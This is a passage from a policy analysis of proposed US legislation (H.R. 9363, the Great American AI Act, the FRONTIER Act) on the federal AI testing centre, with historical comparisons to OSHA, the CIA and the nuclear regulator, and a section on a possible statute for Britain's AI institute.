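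The members have not publicly explained why they dropped "safety" from the name. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own bodies, and a regulator, a research institute and a centre told to promote American industry can all support measurement.

Agreeing when to act on a measurement is harder, because a common threshold would oblige some governments to restrict their own companies, while a better test helps them all. The Centre for Future Generations notes that governments in Seoul also promised shared thresholds for severe risks, which they meant to confirm at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit ended without agreed thresholds.

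### The AI Security and Innovation Act

In the United States, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the proposal closest to the existing arrangement. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he calls it "unhealthy" for every administration to set up a new agency.

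A replacement text drafted for the committee's session, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would keep the centre in NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director's duties would include:

- evaluating and improving defences against misuse, such as jailbreaks and theft of models;
- making voluntary agreements with companies for classified or unclassified testing;
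- assessing systems from the United States and from adversary countries;
- helping NIST's laboratories with standards, and checking whether companies adopt them;
- comparing American AI capabilities with those of adversaries.

The centre already does most of this. Its standing in government would change more. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Under such a law, Chris Fall would have had a right to join the drafting of the June 2026 order. The law would have helped him less when a phone call to Trump or Bessent decided the matter, since a phone call is not an interagency process. The text also contains no penalty for leaving the director out.

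The bill is weak on publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation, but the commerce secretary appoints the director, and a director who wants to keep the job will probably listen if the secretary objects. The bill also forbids publishing information provided by a company without its consent, but leaves unclear whether this covers test results. The centre could argue that the scores are its own because it produces them, though companies would surely argue the opposite, since they supply the models.

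The bill names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not loss of control. The director could still test for loss of control, because the bill allows evaluations of any AI system the director considers relevant. The position under the 2025 instructions is roughly the same.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees can provide less. Transformer explains that a House rule keeps bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators, currently $20 million for the centre. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of fifteen specialists the centre could hire outside the normal civil service rules.

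Under the bill, the commerce secretary "may" conduct a study of moving the centre out of NIST, so a secretary who liked the present arrangement could choose not to. The study would consider only transferring the centre to another agency within the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study, but the text does not require one.

Under the bill, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre or rewrite its basic tasks with a press release. But companies could still refuse access, and senior officials could still ignore the centre's findings or discourage it from publishing.

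### How opponents shape an agency

Putting an agency into law may not protect it as much as its supporters often assume. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that nobody designs American agencies simply to work well, because people who would prefer the agency to fail help negotiate its design.

The group that wants an agency rarely has enough votes to get everything it wants. Opponents can delay the bill in committee or threaten to block it in the Senate, and they use this power to win concessions that make the agency slower or easier to stop. Supporters also worry that the other side will one day run the agency, so they write detailed rules into the law to constrain future managers, which makes the agency less able to adapt. Presidents want agencies they can control.

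The law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970 was one of Moe's examples. Business groups could not prevent a federal agency for workplace safety, but the law divided the work among three bodies. The Labor Department wrote and enforced the standards, an institute in the health department did the research, and a separate commission heard appeals from employers who disputed an inspector's decision.

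The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) was the earlier text of H.R. 9363. A replacement six days later changed the bill in ways that fit this account.

| Subject | Text of 16 June | Text of 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Defining which AI systems the centre covers | NIST, acting through the centre's director | The same, in coordination with the president's science adviser, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA |
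| Standards and guidelines | The director must publish them, after consulting AI developers | No duty to publish |
| The centre's own publications | No special procedure | NIST's internal review, where practicable |
| American leadership in AI | The centre must ensure it | The centre must support activities to ensure it |

The first change matters most. Under the earlier text, the centre itself would have decided which models it was responsible for. The later text involves three officials from outside Commerce, each of whom could delay that decision, much as the NSA could delay encryption standards under the 1989 memorandum. The law would also lapse five years after enactment, and Moe warned that such clauses let opponents reopen a fight they have lost.

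But nobody has said publicly who asked for these changes. The intelligence agencies may have wanted some control over the centre, or the drafters may have thought that people who study foreign hackers would write a better definition. The unanimous vote also fits poorly with Moe's theory, which is about agencies that somebody powerful wants to stop. A centre with no regulatory power gives companies little to fear. The funding cap came from a general House rule, not from hostility to AI testing.

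The bill's supporters disagree about what the centre should do, and that may be more important. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told legislators that he supported putting the centre into law but that it should concentrate on what NIST is "really good at", meaning standards. In MeriTalk's account of the same hearing, Obernolte called the centre's evaluation of models "essential" for other regulators. A statute could make the centre permanent on either man's terms, but on Kratsios's terms it would do less testing, even though it would be safer from abolition.

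### Weak security agencies, and how they grow

Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) argued that Moe's theory fits domestic agencies better than national security agencies. Few outside interest groups care how an intelligence agency is organised, and members of Congress gain few votes by working on it. Presidents and existing departments therefore do most of the designing, and the departments protect what they already have.

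Zegart's main example is the CIA. After the Second World War, the army, the navy, the State Department and the FBI all had their own intelligence work and wanted to keep it. The National Security Act of 1947 gave the CIA the job of coordinating intelligence, but let the departments go on collecting and analysing their own. The agency had little power to make them cooperate. Zegart found that such weaknesses tend to last because the departments that insisted on them remain strong and Congress seldom returns to the subject.

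The American AI centre is in a similar position. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce but cannot direct its members, some of which are far larger and claimed a role in AI testing before the centre existed. On Zegart's account, requiring the director to consult more agencies would not help, and any mistakes Congress makes in the first statute may last for decades.

Her book also contains a more hopeful case, the National Security Council. The same 1947 Act created it with a small staff and vague duties. It became powerful because later presidents found it useful and built up its staff around a national security adviser, a post the Act does not mention. Something similar may be happening to the centre. According to an unnamed Commerce official in a report relayed by CNA, Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross in about April 2026 to manage the centre jointly with Commerce. The three senior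 officials due to move to the White House would report to those two men.

If that account is right, the centre's real host was changing months before anyone announced a move. The reported June halt on publishing would also seem more regular, because Cairncross would have been one of the centre's managers rather than a powerful outsider. The official may have wanted to show that Commerce had been cooperative, so the account needs confirmation.

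Moving the centre informally to the White House would strengthen its weak bargaining position, because its findings would reach the people who decide. But the move would further reduce its independence, and the centre would lose its influence if the president lost interest.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. IFP thinks the centre could do everything in the AI Action Plan with less. The draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

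The centre would license private organisations to audit frontier models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the largest developers would have to be audited twice a year, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

This would prevent large developers from refusing outside examination, which H.R. 9363 does not do. It would also let a small government staff supervise many more tests than it could run itself. But Transformer points out that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. If companies also chose and paid the auditors, those known to be strict might attract few customers. The centre would then have to inspect the auditors' work closely, and it would still need staff who can test models themselves to do that well.

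Licensing could change the centre's routines too. Licence applications come with deadlines and complaints, while research on a test for loss of control does not. When one mandate contains several goals, work that superiors can count tends to displace other work, so the centre might become good at processing licences and slowly lose its scientists. Separate staff and money for research would reduce that danger.

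Opponents shaped this draft much as Moe describes. One clause would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Some people want federal safety rules mainly for their own sake, and others accept them in order to get rid of state laws. In Transformer's view, the clause left the draft with almost no chance in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad.

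The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte hoped to combine several of them for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. Its duties vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

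The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the secretary is the political head of the host department, the centre's influence would depend on whether the secretary asked for its evidence. The export controls of June 2026 are not an encouraging precedent.

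The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Any bill, including H.R. 9363, lapses if it has not become law when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors have to start again.

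### Energy, State or War

The idea of moving the centre out of Commerce, to avoid a conflict between economic growth and safety, is much less advanced, and no bill contains it.

Congress faced a more serious form of this conflict over nuclear power. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s, the commission's critics included some of its own researchers. Small-scale tests had raised doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, but the commission's reactor division preferred to spend money on a new type of reactor. At public hearings, scientists from the government's laboratories said they did not share their managers' confidence in the cooling systems.

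The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, with its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power for evidence. Promotion and the weapons programme went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded that the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Congress had changed the mandate four years earlier, but much of the agency's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and kept their old habits.

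After the accident the regulator became much stricter, and critics instead blamed it for making new reactors slow and expensive. In 2024 Congress partly restored the promotional goal after fifty years, telling the regulator to rewrite its mission so that it would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power.

The split probably still did some good, because a regulator with only one job is easier to hold to it, though nobody can say how the old commission would have behaved after 1975. But unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could refuse a licence, the American AI centre cannot refuse anything. Separating it from promoters would make its advice more independent, but officials could still ignore it.

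The history is especially awkward for a move to Energy, because that department inherited the promotional half of the old commission. Energy also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which Transformer lists among the department's attractions. The move would give the centre excellent laboratories and experience with dangerous secrets. But its host would still work with the companies the centre tests, and the centre might publish even less, because classification is a normal part of Energy's work.

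Moving the centre to the Department of War would bring money and staff with security clearances, but that department buys AI for military use. After its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a centre there. The State Department understands foreign governments but has no comparable laboratories. It could help the centre work with its counterparts abroad, though diplomats may have their own reasons to soften a report on an ally's model or make one on a rival's model harsher.

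An independent agency would avoid these conflicts because no department could overrule it, but it would also lack a cabinet secretary to argue on its behalf. Crowell & Moring note that Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed such an agency for AI safety. Its influence would depend on its powers, which Moe expects opponents to bargain down.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside checks on the NSA would leave the centre where it is. The Defense Department would choose the assessors from research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The assessors' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend for money on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, rather than on AI companies. The plan therefore protects against pressure from developers much better than against pressure from the NSA.

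### A statute for the British institute

The British institute has no statute of its own. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He also wanted to make the companies' voluntary promises on testing legally binding. The government repeatedly delayed the planned bill, and by late 2026 the institute was still part of a ministry.

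The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that evaluators need a legal right of access to models, because companies can otherwise decide what they see. The usual reply is that companies cooperate more fully with a body that has no power over them. The Centre for Future Generations suggested in 2024 that binding rules could weaken the safety institute's good relations with developers, or could stop developers from backing out of their promises. Both could happen at once, since a company might hand over every model the law required but stop volunteering the informal help that makes a test good.

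Moe's account of opponents applies less well to Britain. Moe and Michael Caldwell pointed out in 1994 that a British government with a majority can usually pass the design it wants without concessions to its opponents. The next government can repeal it just as easily, so a statute offers less protection than in Washington. Ministers can also transfer many statutory functions between departments by order, without a new Act.

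A British law would therefore help most by guaranteeing access if an important developer ever refused to cooperate. It would do less for openness, because the institute became the more forthcoming of the two bodies without a statute, and a law that did not require publication would leave the same people deciding what to publish.
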